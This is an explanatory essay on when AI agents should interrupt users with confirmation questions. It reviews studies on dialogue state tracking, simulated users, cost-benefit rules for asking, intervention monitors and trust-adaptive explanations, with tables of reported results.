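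In the paper's main example, the agent has recorded "park" and omitted "centre". The head gives the area slot a probability of 0.81, which is above 0.5, so the agent adds the slot and the LLM fills in "centre". The agent could instead name the doubtful item in a confirmation request, "Should the area be the centre?"

The expensive restaurant shows the other step, deletion. The user had asked only for a moderately priced place to stay with no stars ("I love a little adventure!"). The head gave the restaurant's price range a probability of 0.02, so the agent deleted it.

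Neither step is designed to catch value errors, because the head estimates only whether a slot belongs in the state. If the agent records "north" instead of "centre", the area slot should still get a high probability. If a traveller says "Thursday", meaning the 19th, and the agent chooses a different Thursday, the head can detect that she named a day but not that the date is wrong.

### How much the head and the corrections help

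Dey and colleagues tested three LLMs on 7,368 turns from MultiWOZ 2.4, and the table gives the JGA of each. For the last column, the researchers used the correct labels to decide which flagged missing slots to add and to fill in their values, which gives an upper bound for self-correction.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | With the head | After self-correction | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.34% | 67.13% | 70.51% | 73.15% |
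| Mistral 7B | 65.86% | 68.58% | 69.84% | 74.58% |
| Gemma 7B | 62.12% | 65.05% | 66.27% | 72.15% |

The head improved all three models by almost 3 percentage points before the agent corrected anything. Dey and colleagues suggest that learning to identify the relevant slots helps the LLM write the state, since both tasks use the same internal numbers. Self-correction added another 3.4 points for Llama, but only about 1.2 for Mistral and Gemma. The paper's abstract gives the Llama result, the most favourable of the three.

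The researchers also tested the method on Snips, a collection of single voice commands such as requests to play music. Llama's JGA rose from 92.43% to 93.57% with the head and to 93.71% after self-correction. The test had 700 commands, so Llama got eight more right with the head and another one right after self-correction.

Changing the thresholds reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as these results for Llama on MultiWOZ show. The paper doesn't define its error rates, but they are consistent with the share of turns that have at least one extra or missing slot.

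| Removal threshold | Addition threshold | JGA | Turns with an extra slot | Turns with a missing slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 67.13% | 13.17% | 18.28% |
| 0.1 | None | 68.15% | 11.16% | 18.92% |
| 0.3 | None | 67.24% | 8.24% | 22.86% |
| None | 0.9 | 67.55% | 13.59% | 17.19% |
| None | 0.5 | 69.31% | 16.39% | 12.11% |
| None | 0.4 | 68.97% | 18.28% | 10.74% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 70.51% | 12.83% | 14.44% |

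Raising the removal threshold to 0.3 eliminates more false positives, but the agent also deletes details that the user specified. Lowering the addition threshold to 0.4 recovers more missing details but also adds more that don't belong. With the best pair of thresholds, the agent filled in missing slots in 7.5% of turns.

The paper also reports an AUROC of about 0.87 for Llama with the head and 0.90 after self-correction. These figures cover only slots that are in the state, so they measure how well the head identifies false positives but not its ability to identify omitted slots, which is its main advantage over token probabilities.

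### What the labels count as an error

JGA measures agreement with the labels, which don't always match what the user wants. In one conversation, a user asked for a train on Tuesday after 3.15 pm. The agent offered one that left Cambridge at 3 pm, and the user replied, "That's too early." The head gave the departure station a probability of 0.75, so the agent added "Cambridge". This counted as an error because the user had never named a station. But she had objected only to the time, and if the agent had asked whether she was leaving from Cambridge, she might well have said yes. Recording the station would then have been correct but would still have lowered the agent's score.

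Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) explain in *MultiWOZ 2.4* that details mentioned only by the system generally don't belong in the labels. They corrected labels in about 41% of the validation and test turns and left the training labels unchanged. Dey and colleagues therefore trained their LLMs on noisier labels than they tested them on. Some slots are also ambiguous. "I'm looking for a hotel" may mean a hotel rather than a guest house, or just somewhere to stay, and in another of the paper's examples the agent's turn was marked wrong because it added "hotel-type: hotel".

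### Is 70.51% state of the art?

Dey and colleagues describe Llama's 70.51% as state-of-the-art, but older and much smaller models had already scored higher on the same test. One of them, STAR, scored 73.62% in the paper that introduced MultiWOZ 2.4.

In *ASSIST*, Ye, Feng and Yilmaz (2022) raised STAR's score to 79.41%. They trained a separate model on the corrected validation labels, used it to generate a second set of labels for the training conversations, and then trained STAR on both sets.

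STAR has an advantage because it chooses each value from a predefined list, whereas an LLM has to write it. But SOM-DST, an older model that doesn't need such a list, reached 75.19% with the same extra labels. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that models trained with synthetic data have achieved state-of-the-art results, but leave them out of the comparison because they are hard to build into a complete agent. That may be a good reason to use an LLM, but the omission limits the claim to models of the same kind.

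Whether or not this claim holds, a developer who has already chosen an LLM for other reasons can still use the head to find missing details.

### Does asking work better than correcting silently?

So far the agent has corrected itself without involving the user. To test friction turns, Dey and colleagues had GPT-4o mini play the user and answer a question about each slot the head flagged.

| Model | Silent self-correction | Simulated user's answers | Gain from asking |
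|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.49% | 70.78% | 0.29 points |
| Mistral 7B | 69.84% | 70.21% | 0.37 points |
| Gemma 7B | 66.27% | 66.32% | 0.05 points |

(Llama's score for silent correction differs slightly from the 70.51% in the main results.)

Over the 7,368 test turns, these gains amount to about 21 more correct turns for Llama, 27 for Mistral and 4 for Gemma. The models generated each state only once, and the paper gives no margin of error, so differences this small could be due to chance. Dey and colleagues describe the two approaches as comparable.

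The paper's appendix gives the wording of the questions but not how many the simulated user answered. The threshold results give a rough minimum for Llama. In those results, the agent filled in missing slots in about 550 turns (7.5%), so asking about those slots instead would have interrupted the user in at least that many turns. That is about 26 interruptions for each turn that asking got right and silent correction got wrong, not counting questions about slots the agent might delete.

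Asking the user raised Llama's JGA by 3.65 points, or about 270 turns, compared with doing nothing. But silent correction achieved most of that gain without taking any of the user's time.

### Did anyone rely less on wrong answers?

The experiment with GPT-4o mini doesn't measure overreliance. The researchers trained the LLM only to write dialogue states, so the agent never wrote a reply that a user could accept or reject. Each question came from a template and began by warning the simulated user that some information might be wrong or missing. The simulated user then had to compare the suggested slot with the conversation, which people who over-rely on an agent often fail to do.

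The prompts in the appendix also gave GPT-4o mini no user goal, only the conversation, the slot and the suggested value. A real user would know what she wanted even if she had never typed it. The simulator therefore acted more like a second model checking the first one's work than like a user. A developer could get the same benefit by sending the questions to GPT-4o mini without showing them to the user.

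Even so, the researchers could have counted how often the simulated user agreed with the head's right and wrong suggestions. Frequent agreement with the wrong ones would have been a warning sign, though it wouldn't have shown how real users would respond.

Silent correction can reduce the harm from overreliance without changing how much people rely on the agent. Suppose a user accepts every state the agent produces. Over 100 turns, she would accept about 33 wrong states from Llama with the head alone and about 29 after self-correction. Her rate of overreliance would be 100% in both cases, because she would accept every wrong state.

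### Is the simulated result a lower bound?

Dey and colleagues expect that better simulator prompts could bring the result closer to the ceiling. If so, 70.78% is a lower bound on what Llama could achieve by asking. Real users have a clear advantage over the simulator because they know what they want. They could also stop the agent from deleting details they had specified, which the method for calculating the ceiling doesn't do.

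But a real user may say yes without reading. When the agent flags a detail as possibly missing, it asks whether the slot should have a certain value, and a yes adds it. When the agent flags a recorded detail as possibly wrong, it presents the detail as something the user said, and a yes keeps it. A user who always says yes would therefore add every suggested slot and delete nothing. This is the same as using an addition threshold of 0.5 and no removal threshold, so the effect can be worked out from the paper's threshold results. A user who always says no would add nothing and delete every doubtful slot.

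| How Llama's flagged slots are handled | JGA |
|---|---|
| No correction | 67.13% |
| User always says no | 68.15% |
| User always says yes | 69.31% |
| Silent self-correction | 70.51% |
| GPT-4o mini answers | 70.78% |
| Ceiling | 73.15% |

This calculation assumes the agent uses the same thresholds and wording for its questions. If it does, real users could score below 70.78%, because someone who approved everything would get 69.31%, which is also worse than if the agent had corrected itself without asking. The risk is realistic, given how few of Anthropic's testers rejected a plainly dangerous command.

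The problem comes partly from how the questions are worded. If the agent asked "Shall I remove the expensive restaurant?" instead of asking whether the user had mentioned it, an automatic yes would delete the mistake, and always saying yes would give the same result as silent correction. A developer can therefore limit the damage from inattentive answers by wording each question so that yes accepts the change the head recommends, but users would then also approve the head's mistakes.

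The calculation also shows that JGA is a weak measure of a user's attention, because the simulator that checked the conversation scored only 1.5 points higher than a user who read nothing.

### How far can a simulated user stand in for a person?

Other experiments suggest that simulated users make an agent look better than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators, including GPT-4o mini, on the same 165 customer service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people.

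The simulators gave more information at once than people did and were less likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. GPT-4o, which is larger than the model that played the user for Dey and colleagues, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Short messages made up 1% of its total, compared with 29% for people. A person who answers in one or two words may also put less effort into answering a confirmation request, but the study didn't test that.

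The choice of user simulator can matter more than the effect being studied. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the user. In the experiment by Dey and colleagues, which used only one simulator, the largest gain from asking was 0.37 points.

Checking a simulator before using it is also difficult. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers made a simulated user give more favourable feedback to one agent. Three existing sets of checks missed the change, although it affected the agents' scores and rankings.

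### Treating a yes as evidence

In the experiment with GPT-4o mini, the simulated user's answer went straight into the dialogue state. An agent could instead treat the answer as evidence that might be wrong. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) proposed this in *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems* for systems that often misheard their users. Their method learned from data how much to change the system's confidence in a detail after the user responded to a confirmation.

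Suppose the head gives a missing slot a probability of 0.6, and the user says yes to 95% of correct suggestions. How much her yes is worth depends on how often she also says yes to wrong ones:

| Wrong suggestions she accepts | Probability that the slot is right after a yes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 93% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 95% | 60% |

In the last case, the agent learns nothing from her answer, because she says yes equally often whether the suggestion is right or wrong. If the agent treated her yes as final, it would become certain of a suggestion that still has a 40% chance of being wrong.

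A user study provides some evidence that updating confidence in this way helps. In *Belief Updating in Spoken Language Interfaces*, Bohus reports that users' conversations with a working spoken system became much more effective and efficient. These results concern the system's performance and don't show whether its users became better at noticing mistakes. An agent would also need to estimate how often its users accept wrong suggestions, which Dey and colleagues didn't measure.

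### Beyond a fixed list of slots

After self-correction, Llama's state was still wrong in about 29% of turns, and the simulated user's answers barely changed that figure. Asking can correct only the slots that the head flags, so the agent would neither add nor ask about a missing detail with a probability of 0.3. The slot F1 was 96.5%, so many of these turns may contain only one small or debatable error, but the agent would not warn the user about serious errors either.

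The method also needs a fixed list of slots, and conversations labeled with those slots. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be used directly for new slots or new kinds of task, but note that booking systems usually have well-defined slots.

MultiWOZ's train slots cover the stations, the day, the times and the number of passengers, but not the fare type, so even a perfect head could not have prompted a question about the traveller's advance fare. A developer could add a slot for the fare type, but would first have to realise that it might cause trouble. Nobody could list every such detail in advance for an agent that can edit files, send emails and shop online.

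Later papers use neither a list of slots nor the accountability head. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent gives two numbers at each step. One is its uncertainty about the request, from 0 if the user has specified everything to 1 if critical details are missing. The other is its confidence in the action it has chosen. Separating them is useful because the user can clarify an unclear request but may not be able to tell whether the agent has clicked the right button.

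*CLAIM* (2026) has a model write several possible questions and label each with the kind of information it seeks. The model makes up the labels as it goes and cannot reuse one, so the questions cover different gaps. The system then chooses among the questions based on how much each would reduce its uncertainty. For the traveller, one question might be about the date and another about the fare type, even if no developer had listed either.

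Other researchers have focused on when to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and help it use its tools. The paper warns that without an incentive to do this, models tend to ask safe, generic questions that reveal little. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) labels its examples by a similar rule, that an agent shouldn't default to asking out of caution when it already knows enough to act.

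These methods can cover details that no one has listed, but they rely more on the LLM to detect that something is missing. The accountability head learns from thousands of labeled conversations in which people did or didn't specify an area. An agent that rates its own uncertainty about a request may have no such examples to learn from. If it has already treated the traveller's ticket as flexible, it may rate her request as clear.

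## When is a friction turn worth its cost?

If the booking agent asks every traveller for their fare type, it will save some of them the price of a ticket and waste half a minute of everyone else's time. A few may misread their tickets and miss out on a refund. Whether the agent should ask depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much each outcome matters.

A simple rule can combine these considerations. It is an illustration and not an established formula, and it uses six quantities:

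- *p* is the probability that the agent's answer is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if the user accepts a wrong answer.
- *M* is the loss if she rejects a right one.
- *c* is the cost of the turn itself, mainly the user's time and attention.
- Δ*d* is how much the turn raises the share of wrong answers she catches.
- Δ*r* is how much it raises the share of right answers she rejects.

The answer is wrong with probability *p*, so the turn saves *p* × Δ*d* × *L* on average. The answer is right with probability 1 − *p*, so the turn also loses (1 − *p*) × Δ*r* × *M*, in addition to its own cost. The turn is worthwhile if

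*p* × Δ*d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × Δ*r* × *M* + *c*,

which rearranges to

*p* > (*c* + Δ*r* × *M*) / (Δ*d* × *L* + Δ*r* × *M*).

Suppose a wrong answer costs the user £100, rejecting a right one costs her £20, and the question takes £2 worth of her time. The question helps her catch an extra 40% of wrong answers and makes her reject an extra 5% of right ones. The threshold is then 3/41, or about 7%, so the agent should ask if its answer has more than a 7% chance of being wrong.

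| What changes | Chance of error above which asking pays |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A wrong answer costs £1,000 | 0.7% |
| The user can undo the mistake for £10 | 60% |
| The question costs £10 of her time | 27% |
| She reads carelessly and catches only an extra 10% of errors | 27% |

Stakes and reversibility matter so much because they can change *L* a hundredfold. Considering them also gives an agent some protection against its own confident errors. An agent that sees only a 2% chance of a mistake will still ask about a £1,000 ticket, though not about a £100 one.

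The last row shows the danger of asking too often. A question about an answer with a 15% chance of being wrong is worth about £3 to an attentive user, but costs a careless one more than £1. Users habituate to frequent questions, so an agent that asks about everything may make its important questions worthless. A designer should count this loss as part of *c*.

Under the rule, friction is also less worthwhile if it only makes people warier. In Bo and colleagues' jar task, withholding the last step raised resistance to bad advice by 28 points but lowered use of good advice by 24. With the same costs as in the first example, those effects give a threshold of about 21%.

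### Questions that can't change a decision

Under the rule, the purpose of a friction turn is to make the user check, but her answer may also help the agent choose what to do. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) calculates this second benefit as the expected value of the best decision after the answer, minus the value of the best decision without it, minus the cost of asking.

Suppose the booking agent is 70% sure that the traveller's £60 ticket is flexible. Cancelling returns £60 if the ticket is flexible and nothing if it isn't, while moving the journey to another day is worth £50 to her with either ticket. Without asking, the agent should move the journey, because cancelling is worth only £42 on average. If it asks, it can cancel a flexible ticket and move an advance one, which is worth 0.7 × £60 + 0.3 × £50 = £57 on average. This is £7 more than moving the journey without asking, so if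 the question costs less than £7, the agent should ask it.

If the railway refunded neither kind of ticket, the agent would move the journey whatever she said, so her answer would be worth nothing. But this calculation leaves out the question's effect on the user, who may notice a mistake when asked, even if her answer gives the agent no new information.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that weighs the expected gain from each question against the mental effort it demands of the user, instead of asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed level. They tested it on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with the largest advantage where questions demanded a lot of effort. A developer still has to decide how much weight to give the user's effort.

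### How often to check during a long task

An agent that carries out many steps can ask the user to check its work after each step, only at the end, or at points in between. Suppose a task has 30 steps, each of which takes half a minute and has a 2% chance of going wrong. A check takes the user one minute and catches any mistake. If there is one, the agent repeats every step since the previous check.

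| When the user checks | Average total time |
|---|---|
| After every step | 46 minutes |
| After every 5 steps | 23 minutes |
| After every 10 steps | 22 minutes |
| Only at the end | 29 minutes |

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a fuller model of this trade-off. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents. When a result was wrong, people usually read through the agent's history from the beginning, found the mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. The model uses the time each of these steps takes to place checks where they minimise the expected total time.

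The researchers then had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. This is rare evidence from real users that well-timed interruptions can save time. However, supervising the agent was the participants' job, so they had more reason to pay attention than someone who hands over a task so they can do something else. The study also doesn't show that the model places checks better than a simple rule such as "every ten steps", because it compared the model's checks only with a single final check.

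### Alternatives to asking

An agent can ask the user about a doubtful answer or handle it another way, and the best choice depends mainly on where the missing information is.

| Response | When it suits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | Only she knows what she wants or has | She answers without checking |
| Look it up | A record or website contains the fact | The source is wrong or out of date |
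| Self-correct | The agent has made a slip in its reasoning | It repeats the mistake or spoils a right answer |
| Defer to a stronger model | The task is too hard for the agent | The stronger model makes the same mistake |
| Abstain | No available check can settle the matter | The user loses a right answer |

If the agent can open the traveller's booking confirmation, it should read the fare type there instead of asking her. It needs to ask only if it can't find the ticket, or if the choice depends on a preference, such as which day she would rather travel.

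Self-correction takes none of the user's time, but a model may be a poor judge of its own work. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) reviews an experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. When GPT-4 also judged the plans and revised those it rejected, 55 ended up valid, and it approved 38 of the 45 that were still invalid. When an ordinary program checked the plans against the rules and sent GPT-4 the errors, 88 ended up valid.

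GPT-4's checks caught 16% of the invalid plans and rejected 2% of the valid ones. With the costs from the first example, such checks would be worthwhile if more than about 15% of plans were invalid, so even checks this poor would have been worth running. But they would be a bad safeguard for a robot that could injure someone, because they would miss most of the invalid plans.

Declining to answer fits the same rule. It blocks every answer, right or wrong, so Δ*d* and Δ*r* are both 1. With the penalties from the first example and no extra penalty for declining, the agent should answer if the chance of error is below 7%, ask if it's between 7% and 22%, and decline if it's higher. If the user reads carelessly and catches only an extra 10% of errors, asking is never the best choice, so the agent should answer below 17% and decline above it.

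Samani and Atkeson argue that engineers can manage an LLM as they have long managed noisy sensors and faulty software, by adjusting how much a system relies on it as evidence about its performance builds up. The system can use another source, give the LLM's output less weight, consult it less often, check its output before acting, stop following its earlier advice, or limit its choices. The last three matter most when an agent acts for a user, because they can prevent or interrupt a harmful action.

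They also warn that a system learns only from the outputs it uses or checks. If an agent stops asking about refunds because its answers have been reliable, it may miss a change in the railway's rules. They recommend continuing to check a random sample. An agent that uses friction turns would therefore ask a few questions that the cost rule would reject, which is reasonable if the answers improve later error estimates.

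### Robots that ask for help

A robot planner called KnowNo (2023) is an early example of an LLM system with a statistical rule for when to ask the user. According to Samani and Atkeson, the LLM proposes several possible actions and scores how likely each is to be right. The robot keeps those that score above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks the user to choose.

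KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses past examples to control how often a set of options omits the right one. Suppose a developer has 99 example instructions, knows the right action for each, and wants the robot's set to include the right action 90% of the time. She sorts the 99 scores that the LLM gave to the right actions and uses the tenth lowest as the threshold. If a new instruction comes from the same mix as the examples, its right action's score is equally likely to fall at any position among the sorted scores, so it has a 10% chance of falling below the threshold.

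This works even if the LLM's scores are badly calibrated, because the threshold depends only on the scores that correct actions got in the examples. With worse scores, the robot keeps more options and asks more often. But the 90% is an average over all instructions, so the rate may be lower for some. If a wrong action is the only one above the threshold, the robot still takes it without asking. The method also doesn't weigh the harm of a mistake against the burden of an interruption, which is left to the developer when she chooses the success rate.

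### Predicting failure and predicting benefit

An agent can estimate *p* perfectly and still ask at the wrong time, because the value of asking also depends on Δ*d* and Δ*r*. The user may be unable to improve the most doubtful answer, but a question about a less doubtful one may help them spot the mistake immediately.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found a large gap between predicting an agent's failures and preventing them. They trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail, then either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.94, yet on a set of questions that required several searches, one agent's success rate fell from 64% without interventions to at most 38.5% with them.

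The researchers explain this with two rates. The recovery rate *r* is the share of failing attempts that the intervention rescues, and the disruption rate *d* is the share of successful attempts that it ruins. Intervening raises the success rate only if the agent's failure rate without it is above *d*/(*r* + *d*). This is the same as the cost rule when the intervention itself is given no weight and both kinds of mistake are weighted equally.

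In a trial with 50 simulated household tasks, one agent failed about 89% of the time, and the intervention rescued 12% of failures but ruined 56% of successes. At those rates, the intervention helps only if the agent fails more than about 82% of the time, and the researchers correctly predicted a small benefit. The best result on the full set of 202 tasks was a gain of 2.8 points. The 56% estimate was shaky, though, because the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks in each run.

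A predictor can also look accurate just because it detects hard tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) makes this point about agents that fix software. It recommends comparing attempts at the same problem and judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured directly what would have happened if someone had corrected an agent at a different moment. They recorded 1,864 attempts by two agents, based on Gemma and Qwen models, at tasks in simulated apps, homes and shops. They then replayed each attempt up to every step except the last, added a message and let the agent finish. The message came from one of four sources:

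- Reflection: the agent's own model reconsidered its progress towards the goal.
- Critic: a model checked the work so far in a copy of the environment and suggested a correction.
- Stronger model: a more capable model wrote the next action.
- Memory: a model gave advice based on common failures in earlier attempts.

This produced about 82,000 alternative endings. For each one, the researchers subtracted the original score from the new score to see which corrections rescued a failing attempt and which damaged a successful one.

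In the app tasks, the agents' uncertainty predicted failure moderately well, with AUROCs of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. It predicted much less well when a correction would help. The best signal for this was the probability the model gave to its own step being right, which was one of the worst signals for predicting failure. Even so, its typical correlation with the benefit of memory-based advice was only 0.15. Correcting a successful attempt at a random step lowered its score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1.

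In recoverable attempts, the first clear error usually came in the last third, but the most helpful corrections came in the middle. An agent that waits for an obvious mistake may therefore ask too late. In the train example, the best time to ask about the fare is before the agent looks up the refund rules, when no mistake is visible yet.

Li and colleagues used these results to train a monitor called Value of Steering (VoS), which predicts how much a correction would change the final score and intervenes only if the predicted gain is above a threshold. They set the threshold by choosing a harm budget, the share of successful attempts they are willing to disturb. With a budget of 10%, only 10% of the successful training attempts would have triggered a correction. The share may be higher on new tasks.

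VoS improved results in all 12 combinations of task, agent and time of correction (during or after the attempt), by 7.8 points on average. However, nearly half of the total gain came from one agent's two results on the household tasks. Without them, the average gain is 4.9 points. VoS also beat all five earlier methods in 11 of the 12 combinations.

The results for Gemma's finished attempts at the app tasks support the researchers' main claim especially well. Gemma succeeded 69.0% of the time without corrections, 69.3% with a monitor trained to predict failure, and 73.4% with one trained to predict the benefit of a correction. The difference was smaller when corrections came during the attempt (72.5% and 73.6%, respectively), so predicting failure can sometimes work nearly as well.

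None of the four corrections involved a question to a user, and the experiment had no human participants. Developers could apply the same idea to friction turns by training an agent on whether its questions helped people, but they couldn't replay a conversation from the same point with the same person, who would remember the first attempt. They would have to question a random subset of users and compare their results with those of the other users, which gives much less information about each decision.

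### Can a model learn when to interrupt?

Common methods for training chatbots may make the timing problem worse by teaching models to ask too few questions. If a model is trained on comparisons of single replies, whether made by a person or another model, a direct answer looks helpful immediately, but a question gets no credit for preventing a mistake three turns later. Nath and colleagues argue that these methods are poorly suited to collaboration because people's beliefs change as they talk, but they don't test whether the methods discourage questions.

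The Frictional Agent Alignment Framework (FAAF) trains a model to intervene when collaborators hold conflicting beliefs about something that matters to the task, which is called a frictive state. The model first describes the conflict and then writes a remark that encourages the group to reconsider the evidence without giving away the answer.

The objective has two parts that work against each other. One policy, π_φ, looks for a conflict φ that is hard to resolve, and the other, π_f, writes the intervention *f* that people would most prefer to leaving the conflict alone:

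min over π_φ, max over π_f: E[*P*(*f* ≻ φ | *x*) − β KL(π_f ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π_φ ‖ π_ref)]

Here *x* is the conversation so far, and *P* is the probability that an expert would prefer the intervention. KL measures how far each policy has moved from π_ref, the model before this training, and β sets how much that distance counts.

Solving this directly would be difficult, so the researchers derive a simpler loss for training one model on pairs of better and worse interventions:

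loss = (1 − β(Δ*R* + Δ*R*′))²

Δ*R* measures how much more the new model favours the better intervention over the worse one than the original model did. If the new model makes the better one twice as likely as before and the worse one half as likely, Δ*R* is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. Δ*R* is calculated with the description of the conflict in the prompt, and Δ*R*′ without it. Using both encourages the model to recognise important conflicts as well as respond to them.

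The training data came from two group tasks. In the first, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". If the cards show D, A, 4 and 7, the right choice is A and 7. In the second, three people use a balance to work out the weights of coloured blocks. In both tasks, people challenged one another's reasoning only three or four times per group on average. The researchers so had GPT-4o identify conflicts, write interventions and score them, which eventually produced 68,618 training pairs for the card task and 56,698 for a simulated version of the block task.

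GPT-4o also judged the results by comparing each trained model's interventions with those of a simpler model that had learned only to imitate highly rated examples.

| Conversations | FAAF preferred | Direct Preference Optimization preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Card task | 75.7% | 70.8% |
| Block task, real groups | 90.9% | 89.0% |
| Block task, simulated groups | 91.5% | 82.9% |

FAAF's advantage over Direct Preference Optimization, a common way to train on pairs of replies, was within the margin of error on the real conversations. A separate reward model also gave FAAF higher scores, but it was trained on GPT-4o's scores, so it adds little independent evidence. People checked only 50 pairs of interventions from each task. They often agreed on which was better, but they didn't test whether the interventions helped anyone solve a problem.

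Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, addressed part of this gap by letting conversations continue after an intervention. Copies of GPT-4o mini played the members of each group, and the trained model spoke once in each of 10 turns. In a second version, the researchers told the group members to acknowledge the interventions but not act on them, to simulate people who misunderstand or resist advice.

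| Model that intervened | Card task solved | Card task solved by resistant groups | Wrong beliefs in block task | Wrong beliefs in resistant groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 35.5% | 28.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 41.8% | 42.8% | 16.6% | 8.4% |
| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% | 7.1% | 7.8% |

Groups with FAAF solved the card task most often in both versions. In the block task, wrong beliefs are the share of the group's agreed statements that were incorrect. FAAF did well on this measure, although another method had a slightly lower share in each version.

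Oddly, groups with FAAF solved more card tasks when instructed not to act on its advice. In the block task, these resistant groups agreed on 8.3 statements on average, compared with 5.1 for ordinary groups. The researchers suggest that repeatedly restating the disputed points helped the resistant groups converge. The simulated members may also have failed to resist as instructed, or discussed the problem more. The main comparison doesn't include groups without an intervening model, so it can't show how much of the resistant groups' success was due to friction.

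The researchers used models both to simulate the participants and to judge their success, with GPT-4o extracting the groups' beliefs and solutions from the conversations. They leave tests with people to future work.

More importantly for the cost rule, neither experiment tested whether the model could choose when to stay silent, because it wrote an intervention for every conversation in the first and spoke in every turn in the second. FAAF is therefore better evidence that a model can learn what to say about a disagreement than that it can learn when to interrupt. Nath and colleagues acknowledge timing as an open problem and suggest allowing an intervention only when the task is at risk of failing, or no more than once every few remarks. A fixed limit would reduce habituation, but the agent could still use its one question on an unimportant detail.

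## Should friction depend on who the user is?

A false claim about refunds can cost a traveller her fare if she believes everything the agent says, but it does no harm if she always reads her ticket first. In the first example of the cost rule, the question helped the user catch an extra 40% of wrong answers and was worth asking when the chance of error was above 7%. If a careful traveller already catches 90% of wrong answers and the question raises this to 95%, it is worth asking only when the chance of error is above 50%. An agent that applies the same threshold to both travellers will question the careful one too often or the trusting one too rarely.

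Adapting friction to the user makes sense only if people differ in lasting ways. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that each person's rate of overreliance stayed stable throughout the experiment. Personality tests and need for cognition hardly predicted this rate, so an agent would have to estimate it from the user's behaviour. But *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) reports signs that people use AI help differently depending on which kinds they have already seen. Adapting to a user may therefore change the behaviour the agent is trying to measure.

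Some evidence suggests that adapting support can work. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, a press release about research by Buçinca and Gajos, describes two experiments in which a system learned what kind of support to give. People made more accurate decisions with it than with a system that always gave them the answer. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting, because a system that always gave some other kind of support might also have helped.

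### Trust over 30 decisions

Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether an AI should change its behaviour based on how much the user trusts it. For each of 30 decisions, participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice and learned which answer was correct. They then rated their trust in the AI's help from 0 to 10.

Sixty laypeople with degrees answered two-option science questions, half of them with a well-calibrated AI and half with an overconfident one. Twenty doctors used a well-calibrated AI to choose among four diagnoses for invented patients. The AI was about as accurate as the people it advised. On the science questions, people scored 67% alone, the calibrated AI 71% and the overconfident one 64%. The doctors scored 74% alone.

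When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, their trust in it predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The laypeople showed the same pattern.

These figures don't prove that trust caused the mistakes. Less knowledgeable doctors may both trust the AI more and accept more of its errors. The figures for doctors also come from a small sample. At the accuracy the researchers set, the AI would have given the 20 doctors about 165 wrong diagnoses in total, and only some of those came when trust was high.

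### Matching the help to the user's trust

The researchers then recruited new participants and randomly assigned them to an AI that never intervened, one that intervened at every disagreement, or one that did so only when trust was below 5 or above 8. When trust was low, the AI gave reasons for its answer. When trust was high, it gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong, which the researchers call a counter-explanation.

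The table shows the effect of adapting compared with never intervening, counting only the moments when trust was low or high. Total inappropriate reliance is the underreliance rate plus the overreliance rate. The ranges cover the three combinations of task and AI.

| What the AI added | Fall in the error it targeted | Fall in total inappropriate reliance | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation at low trust | Underreliance: 13–31% | 9–38% | 10–19% |
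| Counter-explanation at high trust | Overreliance: 10–23% | 19–36% | 8–20% |

Using both kinds of explanation in the same session combined their benefits.

The researchers tested pauses only on the science questions with the calibrated AI. When a user's trust was low, a 10-second message that the AI was thinking did little to reduce inappropriate reliance. When trust was high, the AI showed its answer, asked the user to consider it carefully and made her wait 10 seconds before deciding. This pause reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy, although it gave the user no new information.

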